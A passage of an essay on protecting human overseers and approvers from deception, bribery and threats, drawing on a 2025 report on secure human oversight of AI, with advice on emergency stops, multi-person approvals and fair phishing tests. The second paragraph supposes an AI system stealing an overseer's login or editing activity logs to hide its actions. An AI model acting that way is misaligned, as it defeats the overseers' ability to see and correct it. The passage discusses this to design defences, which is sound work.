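Someone who can pause an AI system, widen its permissions or overrule its decisions is also a credential holder. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, analyses this role as if it were a computer system under attack. Overseers need to understand the AI system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. Attackers can give overseers a false picture of the system by tampering with its behaviour, stop them from intervening by flooding their network, take away their control with threats, or change what they want with bribes.

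The attacker may be the AI system itself. Ditz and colleagues consider a model that steals an overseer's login, or one that edits the activity logs to hide what it did. An AI system should therefore be unable to access its overseers' credentials or change the logs, and overseers should get some of their evidence from a source it doesn't control.

They also recommend training in recognising manipulation, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and a secure way to report threats or bribes. They derived these measures by analysis and did not test them, and the training studies are a reason to expect little from training. A reporting channel is cheap and probably more useful, but it fails if overseers think that reporting a threat or bribe will put them under suspicion. The organisation also needs a rule for what the AI system may do when its overseers can't be reached. Stopping it is the safer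 default unless stopping is dangerous, as it might be in a hospital.

### Emergencies, rubber stamps and threats

A company under attack may need to change a key within minutes, and a one-day delay would help the thief. One person should therefore be able to freeze payments, cancel a login or pause an AI system immediately, but resuming should take several people. A deceived employee can then cause an expensive interruption, but not an irreversible loss. Staff should practise these stops in advance so that they don't have to devise them during a theft, as Binance had to.

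Some emergencies do require a release, such as an urgent software fix. The emergency process should require more approvers instead of a wait, and someone should review every use of it the next day. Fraudsters routinely claim urgency, so if this process had fewer checks, it would be the first thing they asked for.

Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. Each may assume that another has checked, and someone who handles 200 requests a day can't read them all. This raises both p and r in the formula, so three careless approvers could leave the company worse off than two careful ones. The company should require multiple approvals only for serious actions, and if approvers never refuse or question anything, it should find out whether they are reading the requests.

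If deception stops working, attackers may turn to bribery or force. Narrow authority, several approvers and a delay still work against these, but the trusted display and the call back do not. Bribing two people costs more than bribing one, and the second may report the offer and expose the first.

Criminals sometimes use force against people known to control money. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. A delay that nobody can shorten gives criminals less reason to threaten a signer, but only if they know about it. A company should therefore publicise the rule that no one can release funds alone, while keeping the signers' names private. It can also give signers a discreet way to signal that they are acting under threat. These measures don't protect someone whose captors demand payment from the employer,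 so the company may also need to provide physical security.

### Test the arrangement fairly

A test should use convincing but harmless requests, such as a transfer from an empty account or a reset of a dummy login. It should cover the help desk and the emergency path as well as normal approvals. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, employees knew that simulated phishing was part of their training, the data protection officer reviewed the plan, and the researchers analysed only anonymous, combined results. These are sensible minimum conditions. Anonymous results make it harder to help a particular person, so someone outside the management chain could hold the names.

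An organisation under pressure to make its tests realistic can go too far. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its first phishing tests too simple. It trains a language model on its staff's correspondence and sends them personalised messages that lead to a copy of its own login page. Real attackers might do the same, but employees who learn that their employer used their private messages to trick them may stop trusting the security team, which depends on their reports. Testers can learn whether a help desk follows its rules without reading anyone's email, inventing a sick child or promising a false bonus. They should explain each test to everyone afterwards and never punish anyone for failing one.

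Click rates are less useful here than records of whether the harmful action would have gone through, who noticed, and whether a report came in time. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the group. For approvals, the equivalent measure is whether someone raises the alarm before the delay runs out.

Testing pairs of approvers can also help estimate r. Suppose that in 100 tests each approver wrongly approves ten requests, including five that both approve. The correlation is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.44. With only five joint failures, the true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not to compare two similar arrangements.

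| Test result | What to change |
|---|---|
| One person completes a grave action alone | Suspend that path until it needs a second person |
| The help desk replaces a signer's key without the full check | Take away its power to replace signers' keys |
| Both approvers accept the same false request | Give them separate sources of information and separate displays |
| The delay runs out before anyone looks at the request | Name a watcher for each shift, then lengthen the delay if needed |
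| Staff notice the problem but don't report it | Simplify reporting and repeat the promise not to punish mistakes |
| Staff use the emergency path for routine work | Fix the normal path, then restrict the emergency one |

A single failure in either of the first two results is enough reason to act, because an attacker would need only one. Success is harder to establish, because the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% even if 30 tests produce no failures. The organisation should repeat the tests after any change to its staff, suppliers or software, and whenever a new AI tool gains permission to act on someone's behalf.
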